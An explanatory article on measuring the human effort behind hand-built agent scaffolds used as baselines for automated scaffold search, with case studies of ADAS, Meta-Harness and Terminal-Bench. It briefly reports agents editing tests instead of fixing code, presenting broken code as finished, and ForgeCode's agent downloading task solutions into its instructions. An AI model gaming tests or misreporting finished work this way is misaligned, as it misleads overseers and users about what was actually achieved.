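# Measuring the human engineering effort behind hand-built agent scaffolds used as baselines

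## Hand-built scaffolds, automated design and the work behind each

In AI agent research, a scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed language model. The model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold gives the model a task, runs the actions named in its replies, and determines when the work stops. Many sources call this a "harness".

People write most scaffolds by hand. In automated design, a model proposes changes to a scaffold, tests them and keeps the useful ones. To show that this search works, researchers compare the scaffold it produces with a hand-built baseline. The gap between the two scores depends on how good the search is and how much work people put into the baseline. Measuring that work means counting hours, test runs, prompt rewrites and failed ideas.

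### A small agent, taken apart

Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs bugs in Python code. Its scaffold could start with a two-sentence prompt: "Find the cause of this bug and change as little code as possible. Stop when the failing test passes." It could offer two tools, one that runs a shell command and returns the output, and one that replaces a passage in a file. It could also have a retry rule. When the model signals that it has finished, the scaffold runs the test. If the test fails, the scaffold calls the model again with the last 50 lines of error output, at most three times.

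In each run, the program first sends the prompt and the bug report to the model. The model's reply names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries that out, adds the result to the conversation, which is the agent's only memory, and calls the model again with the longer text. This continues until a reply contains no tool call, at which point the retry rule applies.

An engineer can change almost everything in a scaffold without changing the model, including whether the model receives 50 or 500 lines of error output, whether it gets three retries or ten, whether it has a tool for searching the code, and how the prompt is worded. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, sorts such choices under six headings (observation, context, control, action, state, and verification with governance) and defines an agent as a model plus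 all six.

A working scaffold can be small. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and stops when the conversation outgrows the model's context window. The paper compares it with two larger products, Claude Code and OpenCode, which add long system prompts, automatic shortening of the conversation, and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

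### How far scores move when only the scaffold changes

The same model's score on a public leaderboard often differs by more than ten percentage points between scaffolds. Guo and colleagues collected scores for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks graded by test scripts. Among the 20 models with results under at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points, and 14 models had a gap of at least 10 points.

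The table gives some of the ranges in the survey. The last two rows are historical results for 2024 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug repairs in real Python projects. The highest entry for Claude Opus 4.6 belongs to a scaffold produced by automated search, which *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes.

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score (scaffold) | Highest score (scaffold) |
|---|---|---|---|
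| GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) |

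These are observations, not an experiment. Guo and colleagues warn that different teams submitted the entries, which may also differ in prompts, versions and budgets.

*How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) statistically splits the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between models and scaffolds, and concludes that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) instead finds that scores vary more with the model. Across many benchmarks, the estimated effects of different models span 0.451 score units, 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by those of different scaffolds.

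Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each method counts. The Harbor analysis assigns every scaffold one number for all models, so a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another gets a number near zero. *MedicalHarness* (2026) avoids this by defining the scaffold's share of the variation as $(SS_H + SS_{MH})/SS_T$, where $SS_H$ is the variation between scaffolds on average, $SS_{MH}$ is the variation that belongs to particular pairings of model and scaffold, and $SS_T$ is the total. These pairings mattered in a test on banking conduct rules, where *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that one model handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases correctly across five scaffolds, while the choice of scaffold had no detectable effect on another model.

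The most careful experiment found smaller differences between scaffolds than the leaderboards show. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, then reran many of the same combinations because an agent's score varies a little from run to run. On their large set of coding tasks, eight of twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds running the same model were within 5 points. But OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on one model, and on a smaller set of hard tasks it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on another model. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, likewise found that pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points within a model, though the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

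Leaderboards show gaps of 14 or 20 points between scaffolds, while a controlled test mostly shows fewer than 5. Differences in the benchmarks and in the limits on each run could explain part of this. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching scaffolds on the updated Terminal-Bench 2.1 lowered scores by up to 29.9 points, but the gap closed with a larger budget per task. The work behind the scaffolds also differs. Liu and Han used theirs as shipped, while several teams have optimized directly for Terminal-Bench 2.0. That optimization plausibly accounts for some of the extra spread.

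Liu and Han cite a five-scaffold study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full adapter. Engineering work does not always raise scores, however. They also cite 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold that brought no significant gain on a fixed model.

### Automated design, step by step

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), gave the engineer's work to a language model they call the meta agent. In their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, the meta agent is given a framework of under 100 lines of code that handles basics such as calling a model and formatting a prompt. The meta agent then writes one Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. The function can combine prompts, repeated calls and checks in any way.

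The method needs two separate sets of tasks. The designer may see results on the development set (which Hu and colleagues call the validation set) while still changing the scaffold, but nobody sees results on the held-out test set until the scaffold is frozen. A designer who keeps whatever does well on the development set will partly fit the scaffold to those tasks, and will sometimes keep a change that did well only by chance. Fresh tasks therefore give a fairer estimate of how the scaffold will do on new work.

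The search then runs as follows:

1. The researchers fill an archive, which is a growing list of agents with their code and scores, with agents that people designed.
2. The meta agent receives the archive in its prompt, describes a new idea and writes the code for it. It reviews its own draft twice, looking for mistakes and for too close a resemblance to earlier agents.
3. The program runs the new agent on the development set. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
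4. The new agent goes into the archive with its development-set score, and the cycle starts again.

Hu and colleagues ran 25 of these cycles on ARC, a collection of visual grid puzzles, and 30 on each of four other benchmarks. They used 20 development tasks and 60 test tasks for ARC, 32 and 166 for GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and 128 and 800 for the other three benchmarks.

In the ARC run, ideas accumulated in the archive. In the third cycle, the meta agent wrote an agent that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best. Different kinds of feedback appeared in cycles 5, 11 and 12. The best agent of the run combined these ideas. It generates five candidate programs, collects comments from a simulated human reviewer and three "expert" roles, revises each surviving candidate up to three times, and forms a final answer from the top three.

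In the final comparison on the test tasks, the best discovered agent scored 53.4% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and the best hand-designed agent scored 39.0%. On the reading benchmark DROP, their F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, were 79.4 and 65.8. The gaps were smaller on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU (69.6% against 65.9%) and on GPQA (34.6% against 31.6%). All of these agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the absolute scores are outdated. The meta agent used a version of GPT-4.

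The hand-designed side consisted of five agents on ARC and seven elsewhere, all well-known designs from the literature. Hu and colleagues rewrote them in the same framework that the meta agent used, and they describe the settings of most of them:

- Chain-of-thought tells the model to reason step by step before it answers.
- Self-consistency draws five such answers and combines them.
- Self-Refine lets a critic prompt comment on an answer and revises it up to five times, stopping early if the critic finds nothing wrong.
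- LLM-Debate has several assigned roles argue for two rounds.
- Quality-Diversity makes three passes to collect answers that differ from one another.
- Step-back abstraction, which they left out on ARC, asks for the underlying principles first.
- Role assignment, also absent on ARC, picks an expert role and answers in it.

Hu and colleagues do not state how many hours they spent on the baseline agents, whether they tuned them on the development set, how often they revised the prompts, or whether they discarded any versions. For the automated search, they report the number of cycles, the model versions and the cost in API fees, which was about $500 for a run on ARC and about $300 for a run on one of the other benchmarks.

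The search also involved human work. People wrote the framework, the benchmark descriptions and the meta agent's prompt, which includes a list of common coding mistakes that Hu and colleagues collected and found helpful. The archive started with the seven baselines, so the search also drew on earlier researchers' designs. A search that started with an empty archive still beat all the hand-designed agents, and on MGSM it scored 67.5%, higher than the seeded search.

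### How a person builds a scaffold, and what to count

An engineer working by hand follows a similar loop. She reads the records of failed runs, looks for a pattern, changes something, reruns the agent, and keeps or reverts the change. She might notice that the bug-fixing agent sometimes edits the test instead of the faulty code. She can add a sentence to the prompt that forbids this, or make the editing tool refuse to open test files. The essay *Agent Harness Engineering* describes a real case in which an agent kept presenting broken code as finished, and the fix was to build an automatic type check into the agent's loop.

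Much of this work happens without a fixed set of test tasks. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers of agents in pilot or full use and interviewed 20 teams. Developers described how they write prompts for 53 systems. They wrote the prompts entirely by hand for 34% of these systems and drafted them with help from a language model for 45%. Only 9% used an automatic prompt optimizer. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback and live comparisons of versions. These teams can report their hours, but they have no series of development-set scores to report alongside them.

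Four quantities are worth recording for a baseline in a research paper. A person-hour is one hour of one person's work on the scaffold. An iteration is one cycle of changing the scaffold, scoring it on the development set and deciding what to do next. A prompt revision is a saved change to the text the model receives, whether or not anybody scored it. A variant is any distinct version that somebody ran and scored, and a failed variant is one the designer then dropped.

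Here is an invented history of the bug-fixing agent, with a development set of 40 tasks.

| Step | Person-hours | Prompt revisions | Tasks passed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2 | 0 | 18 | starting point |
| Forbid edits to tests; three wordings saved, only the last scored | 1 | 3 | 22 | keep |
| Raise the retry limit from three to six | 0.5 | 0 | 21 | revert |
| Add a code-search tool and mention it in the prompt | 5 | 1 | 27 | keep |

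The engineer has spent 8.5 person-hours on three iterations, four prompt revisions and one failed variant. None of these numbers can be calculated from the others. She could have spent the same 8.5 hours on 17 half-hour tweaks, which would have given her far more chances to keep a lucky score. The number of iterations is a poor guide to labour because one of hers took ten times as long as another, and Meta Agent Search runs 30 unattended. The count of prompt revisions leaves out the retry limit and all the search tool's code, but includes two wordings that she never scored.

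Failed variants show how many attempts the designer rejected, but not how long each one took. They are also the easiest of the four to lose. This agent's finished code sets a limit of three retries, for example, but doesn't show that anyone tried six.

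## How an under-tuned baseline inflates the gain

Let $A$ be the score of an automatically designed scaffold. Let $H(e)$ be the score that a hand-built scaffold reaches after people have put effort $e$ into it, with the same model and the same held-out tasks. A paper that compares the two reports the gain $A - H(e_0)$, where $e_0$ is the work that the baseline really got. If $e_1$ is the work that a proper attempt would have taken, then

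$$A - H(e_0) = \big[A - H(e_1)\big] + \big[H(e_1) - H(e_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain over a properly tuned baseline. The second is the extra gain that appears only because the baseline was under-tuned, which a competent engineer could have achieved without any automated search.

The invented bug-fixing agent passed 18 of its 40 tasks in its first version and 27 after a further 6.5 person-hours. If these were held-out results and a search produced a scaffold that passed 29, the search would gain 11 tasks over the first version but only 2 over the later one. Less than a day of engineering would account for the other 9. A worse search that reached 25 tasks would still beat the first version by 7, but it would fall 2 short of the later version.

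Researchers have to decide how much effort, $e_1$, counts as a proper attempt. They can set $e_1$ at the point where a little more work no longer raises the score, which tests how good hand-built scaffolds can get. They can also set it equal to the human work that went into the automated system, which tests whether an hour of work is better spent on that system or on a hand-built scaffold. Either choice is defensible, but the paper should state which one was used.

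Researchers rarely measure $H(e_1)$, but a rival scaffold can bound it from below. If another team's hand-built scaffold scores $B$ with the same model on the same tasks, then human work can reach at least $B$, and the gain over a well-tuned baseline is at most $A - B$. This bound is reliable only if $B$ is a valid score and the difference is larger than the noise in both measurements.

### Where human work goes uncounted

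When the baseline is missing engineering work, the reported gain is too large by $H(e_1) - H(e_0)$. This error almost always favors the automated system, because an engineer who keeps her best version rarely ends up with a worse scaffold by working longer.

People can also work hard on a baseline and not report the effort. The gap between the scores is then correct, but readers draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose a paper describes the 27-task version of the bug-fixing agent as "a simple scaffold" and reports a gain of 2 tasks. A suspicious reader assumes the scaffold was a first draft, guesses that a day's tuning would add several tasks, and discounts a real gain by concluding that the search lost. A trusting reader budgets two hours to build a scaffold that took more than eight.

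Finally, human effort can go unnoticed in the automated system itself. People usually write the seed scaffold from which the search starts, define the search space (the parts the search may change and the framework in which it writes its code), and write the meta-prompts that instruct the model doing the designing. Meta Agent Search relied on all three. This work raises $A$, and a reader who doesn't know about it credits the search with what people contributed.

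For a seed scaffold there is a simple correction. If the seed scores $S$ before the search touches it, then

$$A - H(e_0) = \big[A - S\big] + \big[S - H(e_0)\big]$$

and the search can claim only $A - S$. If the search for the bug-fixing agent had started from the 27-task version, it would have added 2 tasks, however weak the baseline in the results table. No such subtraction exists for a search space or a meta-prompt. To measure their contribution, somebody has to rerun the search with cruder ones.

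### Meta-Harness and its many baselines

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent designs scaffolds. The agent has access to a folder with the code, scores and complete run records of every earlier scaffold. It chooses what to read and writes new scaffolds, which a separate program scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold passed 76.4% of trials. The table compares it with five of the nine hand-built scaffolds in the paper, whose scores the team took from the public leaderboard.

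| Hand-built scaffold | Score | Lead of the automated scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 18.4 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 13.5 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 1.7 |
| Capy | 75.3% | 1.1 |
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | −5.4 |

A writer could accurately report either a gain of 18 points or a loss of 5 from this table. The team deserves credit for putting the most informative comparison, the one with Terminus-KIRA, first.

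Terminus-KIRA is a hand-built scaffold from KRAFTON AI and Ludo Robotics. It improves on Terminus 2 by letting the model call tools directly, whereas Terminus 2 extracts commands from the text of the model's replies. It also caps the length of command output and makes the model go through a checklist before declaring a task finished. If Terminus 2 stands for $H(e_0)$ and KIRA for $H(e_1)$, the 13.5-point gain splits into 11.8 points that people had already gained by engineering the scaffold by hand and 1.7 points over the tuned baseline.

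The search also started from these two scaffolds. Its winning design is KIRA plus roughly 80 lines of code. Before the model's first turn, the new code runs one shell command that lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. It adds the result to the prompt, which saves the model two to four turns of exploration. This helped on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that need unusual software such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries. Because KIRA is both the strong baseline and the starting point, at most 1.7 of the 76.4 points can be credited to the search.

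Even those 1.7 points are uncertain, since they amount to about one and a half tasks out of 89. Entries on Terminal-Bench's later leaderboard, for version 2.1, have margins of error of 2.0 to 2.9 points each. The search also used the same 89 tasks for development and for the final score, which invites selection inflation, the part of a best score that comes from picking the luckiest of several noisy results. *Meta-Harness* defends this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and notes that the builders of KIRA and other scaffolds also tuned on it. The team checked the new code by hand and with text searches for leaked task details. These checks can catch hard-coded answers but can't detect selection inflation.

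The search log lists KIRA's starting score as 64.4%, ten points below the leaderboard figure, and the paper does not explain the difference. All the scores quoted in the log are multiples of 1/90, which suggests the search ran 90 trials on some subset of the tasks, perhaps the harder ones. The first six new candidates all scored below 64.4%, and the seventh was the winner.

ForgeCode's lead of 5.4 points is no more reliable. The *Meta-Harness* team could not reproduce its 81.8% score from the published code. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, ForgeCode's agent had several times downloaded a task's solution from the internet and put it into its own instruction file. The organisers rescored those trials to zero but did not name the model involved or give a new total. The 81.8% score therefore cannot serve as the bound $B$.

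Claude Code's developers have almost certainly spent far more hours on it than anyone spent on KIRA, but they built it for working programmers, not for these 89 tasks. The effort $e$ in the formula must therefore count only effort aimed at the tasks in the test. Otherwise, a famous product looks like a heavily tuned baseline when it is untuned for those tasks.

Some of Claude Code's 18.4-point deficit came from broken tasks rather than missing work or better search. In May 2026 the team behind Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine depended on outside resources that had changed since release, eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution, and others had instructions that contradicted their tests, such as one that asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL. After the repairs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1 points, the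 largest gain among the combinations that the team displayed. The ranking of 19 agents barely changed, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Spearman correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Still, Claude Code trailed Terminus 2 by 4.9 points with Opus 4.6 on version 2.0, but leads it by 2.7 to 4.3 points on all three models that both have run on the 2.1 leaderboard.

With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the automated scaffold scored 37.6%. It led the best hand-built entry, Goose, by 2.1 points, KIRA by 3.9 and OpenHands by 23.7. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which describes another automated search, reports a score of 47.5% on the same benchmark, 2.5 points above KIRA. These results make it plausible that a search can add a few points to a scaffold that people have already tuned for the benchmark, but they don't support a claim of ten or twenty points.

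The mathematics experiment in *Meta-Harness* has the same structure, with a baseline that took less work to build. The search designed a scaffold that looks up solved problems and shows them to the model before it tries a new one. The abstract gives an average gain of 4.7 points across five models, compared with using no lookup. Ordinary lookup with BM25, a decades-old formula for ranking documents by shared words, gained 3.4 points, so the designed scaffold beat it by 1.3. The search took 40 iterations and 109 candidates to produce that 1.3-point improvement over BM25.

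The automated side also takes human work, as the paper's practical advice shows. The coding agent receives a "skill", a text that tells it what to produce and what it may not touch. The team says the quality of this text has the strongest influence on whether the search works, and found that rewriting it mattered more than changing the number of iterations or candidates. It advises several short trial runs of three to five iterations to debug the skill. A full run takes a few hours of machine time. The paper does not report how many hours people spent on the skill or how long KIRA took to build, although one of its authors works at KRAFTON and could probably have found out.

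### Nineteen tasks built by hand

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in that it engineered its hand-built agents systematically. Over about six weeks, each author built and tuned agents for one to three benchmarks, while the group also read the literature and improved its shared framework. The 19 tasks include financial questions, medical calculations, murder mysteries, trip planning, airline baggage fees and customer service. All the agents in this comparison ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. The authors tuned on validation data and scored the agents on held-out tests.

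Their main product was a fixed workflow for each task, a Python program that calls tools in a set order. Some tools were ordinary functions, and others were "pseudo-tools", which the workflow calls like functions but which send one narrow piece of the problem to a language model. For comparison, they put the same tools into a ReAct loop, in which the model chooses its next step after every result. They also tried single prompts without tools or worked examples, using both a default version generated from the task description and a hand-tuned version.

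| Agent | Average score, 19 tasks | Model cost per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.47 | $0.44 |
| Hand-tuned prompt | 0.56 | $0.46 |
| ReAct loop with hand-built tools | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Hand-built workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |

The workflows gain 0.17 over the default prompt but only 0.08 over the tuned prompt, so tuning a single prompt removed about half of their apparent advantage at almost no extra running cost. People built both the prompts and the workflows in this example, but the arithmetic would be the same if an automated search had written the workflows.

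The tuned prompt beat the workflow on 9 of the 19 tasks, sometimes by a lot (0.98 against 0.63 on questions about a table of penguins). Its worst losses include two tasks that it could hardly attempt, because they require an agent to operate a medical records system or a shop's order database. On the other 17 tasks, the default prompt averages 0.52, the tuned prompt 0.62 and the workflows 0.63, so tuning the prompt removes nearly all of the workflows' advantage.

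Kumar and colleagues report that much of the tuned prompts' improvement came from instructions that suggest a procedure for the model to follow, and that the average falls to 0.50 without them. One could object that these prompts were therefore workflows themselves. The 0.50 is the right figure for testing whether a procedure works better in code than in a prompt. But an engineer trying to get a good score would write the procedure into the prompt, since it takes only a paragraph, so a baseline that forbids this is under-tuned.

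The same paper also reports a strong result for automation. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues let a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write and revise the workflows. In each round, the model read the current code, a summary of the calls made and their cost, and some failed cases, then proposed a rewrite. The program kept the rewrite if accuracy rose on the training tasks, and broke ties using a separate evaluation split. In the best version, the pseudo-tools also came from an automatic procedure, which extracted recurring reasoning steps from records of earlier runs. This version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built workflows.

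That 0.21 gain needs several corrections. The learned score is the best that any round achieved on the evaluation split, while the hand-built score comes from the held-out test. The two sets contain different tasks, and in at least one case they differ greatly in difficulty. The hand-built trip planner scored 0.21 on the test but 0.50 on the evaluation split before the search had changed anything. In a separate experiment, the group searched over combinations of models and methods, then retested the best ones on held-out tasks. The best medical calculator fell from 78% to 42%, and the best agent for basketball contract rules fell from 90.5% to 69.6%, though several others held steady or improved.

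Much of the remaining gain comes from plain Python. On three tasks no language model was needed, and the learners wrote long programs that pick the facts out of the text and search for a solution. The version that averaged 0.76 did this on meeting planning and trip planning and scored 1.00 on both, while the hand-built workflows scored 0.37 and 0.21. On the other six tasks, that version averaged 0.68 and the hand-built workflows averaged 0.63.

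Whether to count the Python solutions depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the goal is to plan trips, a free program that gets them all right is an excellent result, and Kumar and colleagues found that most such solutions worked on new cases. The solutions are weaker evidence that a search designs better scaffolds than people do, because an engineer who asked whether trip planning needs a language model could have written the same kind of program. Much of the gain on those two tasks therefore probably belongs in the second bracket of the formula.

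The engineers' experience matters too. Most of the authors were current or future master's students, and the paper jokingly calls their method "graduate student descent". Even if all nine had worked on nothing else for six weeks, they would have had less than three weeks per task. Experienced engineers might well have done better. It would be unfair to single out this paper, because most papers in the field disclose nothing about who built the baseline or how long they worked on it.

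The learned side also relied on human work. Its automatic tool-builder took its reasoning steps from successful runs of the hand-engineered agents, so it started from the students' understanding of each task.

Another experiment in the paper comes close to a direct test for under-tuning. Kumar and colleagues gave the hand-built workflows themselves to the revising model, on 15 tasks. A single rewrite raised the score on the evaluation split from 33% to 100% on meeting planning and from 50% to 86% on recognising geometric shapes, so those baselines plainly had easy improvements left. On nine of the 15 tasks, up to six rounds brought no improvement on that split, but this doesn't prove that those workflows were well tuned, because the search may only have got stuck near its starting point. The hand-built trip planner, for example, stayed at 50%, while a run that started from the tools alone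 reached 100%.

Even allowing for all this, the learned workflows probably have a modest advantage. On the three mystery and allocation tasks, where the authors saw no Python shortcuts, learned workflows with the hand-built tools averaged 0.73, against 0.62 for the baseline. The choice of split still favours the learned workflows, so their true average is likely lower than 0.73.

### Earlier cases in machine learning

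Under-tuned baselines have inflated gains in machine learning before. In 2017 the best language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard newspaper text, used elaborate new network designs, including one produced by an automated search. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) went back to the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, and tuned its training settings thoroughly with an automatic tuner. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better), compared with 62.4 for the automatically designed network. A year of apparent progress had come partly from comparing new designs with an under-tuned old one. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) found much the same for image generators. It tried 100 random settings per dataset for each of seven variants of the generative adversarial network, and found that most could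 reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts and that none consistently beat the original.

The closest precedent is neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) replaced the search algorithm with random choices from the same set of designs. Random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the Penn Treebank, while DARTS, a leading search method, had reached 55.7. People had written the set of designs, so much of the credit for both results belonged to them. Earlier papers had neglected the random search baseline, which suggests that a paper on automated scaffold design should include one too.

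### When a zero-effort baseline is the right one

There is a good reply to all of this. A small firm with no engineer to spare will never build a properly tuned scaffold. Its alternative to automated design is the scaffold it already has, so $A - H(e_0)$ is exactly the gain it would get, and $H(e_1)$ describes a world it doesn't live in. Some of these gains are also very cheap. In one medical experiment by Kumar and colleagues, automatically extracted tools raised accuracy from 58.2% to 66.4% over a hand-written set, for about 30 cents and ten minutes of computing. (They tried 12 variants and reported the best.)

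The reply is correct, and it supports the claim that automated search improves on an untouched scaffold at a stated price. But showing that search designs better scaffolds than people do would require comparing its results with scaffolds that people had tried to improve.

Even the more modest claim requires a careful choice of baseline. A firm without an engineer still needs someone to assemble development tasks, write a scoring program and debug the instructions to the searching model, so that human work should be counted as part of the automated approach. The firm could also download a better scaffold, such as the open-source Terminus-KIRA. Terminus-KIRA scored 74.7% on Terminal-Bench with Opus 4.6, so for a firm using that model on similar work, the search gained 1.7 points over a scaffold that required no engineering.

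## Counting person-hours

An engineer who spends an afternoon dealing with a faulty grading script may or may not count that time as work on her scaffold. Unless a paper states its rule for such cases, its hour count is hard to compare with those in other papers.

### What goes into the count

Building a scaffold by hand involves at least six kinds of work:

- Design is deciding what the agent should do and in what order, including ideas that nobody ever runs.
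- Prompt writing covers the instructions and any worked examples.
- Tool interfaces are the tools, the descriptions that the model reads and the error messages it gets back.
- Reading failed runs means going through the records to find out what went wrong. It often leaves no trace in the code, so people forget it.
- Debugging is repairing the scaffold's own code.
- Evaluation plumbing is the code that starts the tasks, collects the results and grades them.

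In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) define a scaffold even more broadly. They include everything except the model itself, such as the sandbox the agent runs in, automatic checks around the model, and settings like temperature. They cite one engineer's account of building custom code checkers, logging and browser access for an agent, and another's of revising a grading agent's prompt over several rounds. A count of prompt-writing hours would miss most of this work. Seong, Yin and colleagues call such work painstaking but don't give any hours for it. They work for a company that plans to sell an automated replacement for it.

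Their list also includes the choice of model. When a comparison holds the model fixed, the count excludes hours spent choosing between models but includes hours spent adjusting the chosen model's settings.

When it is unclear whether an hour belongs to the baseline, it does if no one would have spent it on a paper without a hand-built baseline. Four cases are common enough to need their own rules.

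| Case | Count towards the baseline | Give as a separate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited open-source code | Time spent choosing, reading and adapting it | Its name, version and score before any changes |
| Published technique copied in | Time spent reading about it, implementing it and tuning it | The publication it came from |
| Infrastructure that both sides use | Only the parts written for the baseline alone | Total hours on the shared parts |
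| Repairs to the benchmark | Nothing | Hours, the repaired tasks, and new scores for both sides |

Inherited code is the most misleading factor in a count of person-hours. An engineer who downloads Terminus-KIRA and spends three hours adapting it would count only those three hours, even though other people had already tuned the scaffold. If she doesn't report the starting score, her three hours seem to account for the whole final score. She can't add the original developers' hours because they never published them.

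Published techniques raise the same problem in a milder form. Self-consistency took months to invent, but human engineers and automated searches can now both use it without repeating that work. Leaving the inventors' hours out of both totals keeps the comparison fair.

Shared infrastructure helps both scores, so counting the time spent building it toward the baseline would exaggerate the work behind the baseline. But if a framework suits the search and forces a human engineer to work around it, the time she spends on workarounds counts toward the baseline.

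Repairs to the benchmark can change scores a lot without any work on a scaffold, as they did for Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, so the count excludes hours spent on them. If an engineer finds a broken task while reading failed runs, only the reading time counts. Hours spent on the adapter that connects a particular scaffold to the benchmark also count, because the adapter belongs to that scaffold. A fuller adapter can multiply a scaffold's score, as in the study that Liu and Han cite, so leaving out adapter hours could omit the most productive work.

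Time an engineer spends on variants she later drops counts in full. Time spent waiting for a test run does not count unless she sits and watches it. A one-hour meeting of three people counts as three person-hours. The same rules should apply to the people who wrote the seed scaffold, search space and meta-prompts for the automated system, so that the two totals are comparable.

### Work done with a coding assistant

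Hours alone understate the work that goes into a scaffold when a coding assistant writes part of it. Suppose the engineer asks an assistant to write the bug-fixing agent's search tool. She spends 1.5 hours describing the tool and checking the code, instead of the 5 hours it took her by hand. The agent is the same, but her total falls from 8.5 person-hours to 5. A reader who relies on that total to plan the same build without an assistant will budget too little time.

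She should therefore record human hours, assistant runs and tokens separately. A run is one instruction that the assistant works on until it stops. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Providers bill by them, so the number is usually easy to find. The line for the search tool might read "1.5 person-hours, 6 runs, 2.4 million tokens", followed by the name and version of the assistant's model.

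Human hours include time spent writing instructions, reviewing the results and watching the assistant work, but not time the engineer spent on something else. These are becoming harder to separate. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 57 open-source developers and concluded that its time measurements were unreliable for those who used several agents at once. Some developers also struggled to report their hours because they worked on unrelated tasks while an agent was busy.

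A workable rule is to count the time a person spends attending to the work. An engineer who supervises two agents for an hour has worked one hour, however long the agents ran in total. If only one of them was working on the scaffold, she should count only the part of the hour she spent supervising that agent.

An assistant can also do so much that the baseline is no longer hand-built. If the engineer decides what to change and the assistant writes the code, a person has still designed the scaffold. But if the assistant reads the failed runs, proposes changes, tests them and keeps the best, the design is automated, and the paper is comparing one search with another. The effort report should state who chose the changes, because readers can't tell from the hours.

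### Logs and sampling

The most reliable record is a log that the engineer keeps while she works. Each entry needs a start time, an end time, the kind of work and the version of the scaffold. An entry can be as plain as "14:10 to 15:25, read 12 failed runs, version 3".

Some evidence suggests that people report their time well when they do it task by task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to report how long each programming task took and to record their screens. On the tasks where the team compared the two, AI tools lengthened the work by 24% according to the self-reports and by 25% according to the recordings. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the two percentages would also agree if every developer overstated every task by the same proportion.

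An engineer who won't keep a log can answer random prompts instead. A program picks random moments in her working week and asks what she is doing. If she works $T$ hours, receives $n$ prompts and is busy with the scaffold at $k$ of them, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat{h} = T\,\frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = T\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}, \quad \hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}$$

If an engineer answers 40 prompts in a 40-hour week and is working on the scaffold at 10 of them, the estimate is 10 hours with a standard error of 2.7. The true figure could easily be 5 hours or 15. After four such weeks, the estimate is 40 hours with a standard error of 5.5, so the relative error falls from 27% to 14%. Sampling therefore suits projects that last for weeks and is almost useless for an afternoon of prompt tuning. Unlike any reconstruction from code, it counts time spent reading and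 thinking, and its random error is known.

### Reconstructing hours from commits

Most engineers keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which records the time of each commit, or saved set of changes. If nobody logged the hours worked, researchers can roughly estimate them from these timestamps.

The usual method appears in the documentation of *git-hours*, a small free program. It handles each author separately:

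1. List the author's commits in order of time and calculate the gap between each commit and the next.
2. If a gap is no longer than a chosen threshold, treat it as working time and add it to the total.
3. If a gap is longer, end the session there, leave the gap out and start a new session at the next commit.
4. Add a fixed allowance for every session, because the work before its first commit left no earlier timestamp.

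In symbols, with gaps $g_i$, threshold $\tau$, allowance $a$ and $s$ sessions,

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{g_i \le \tau} g_i + s\,a$$

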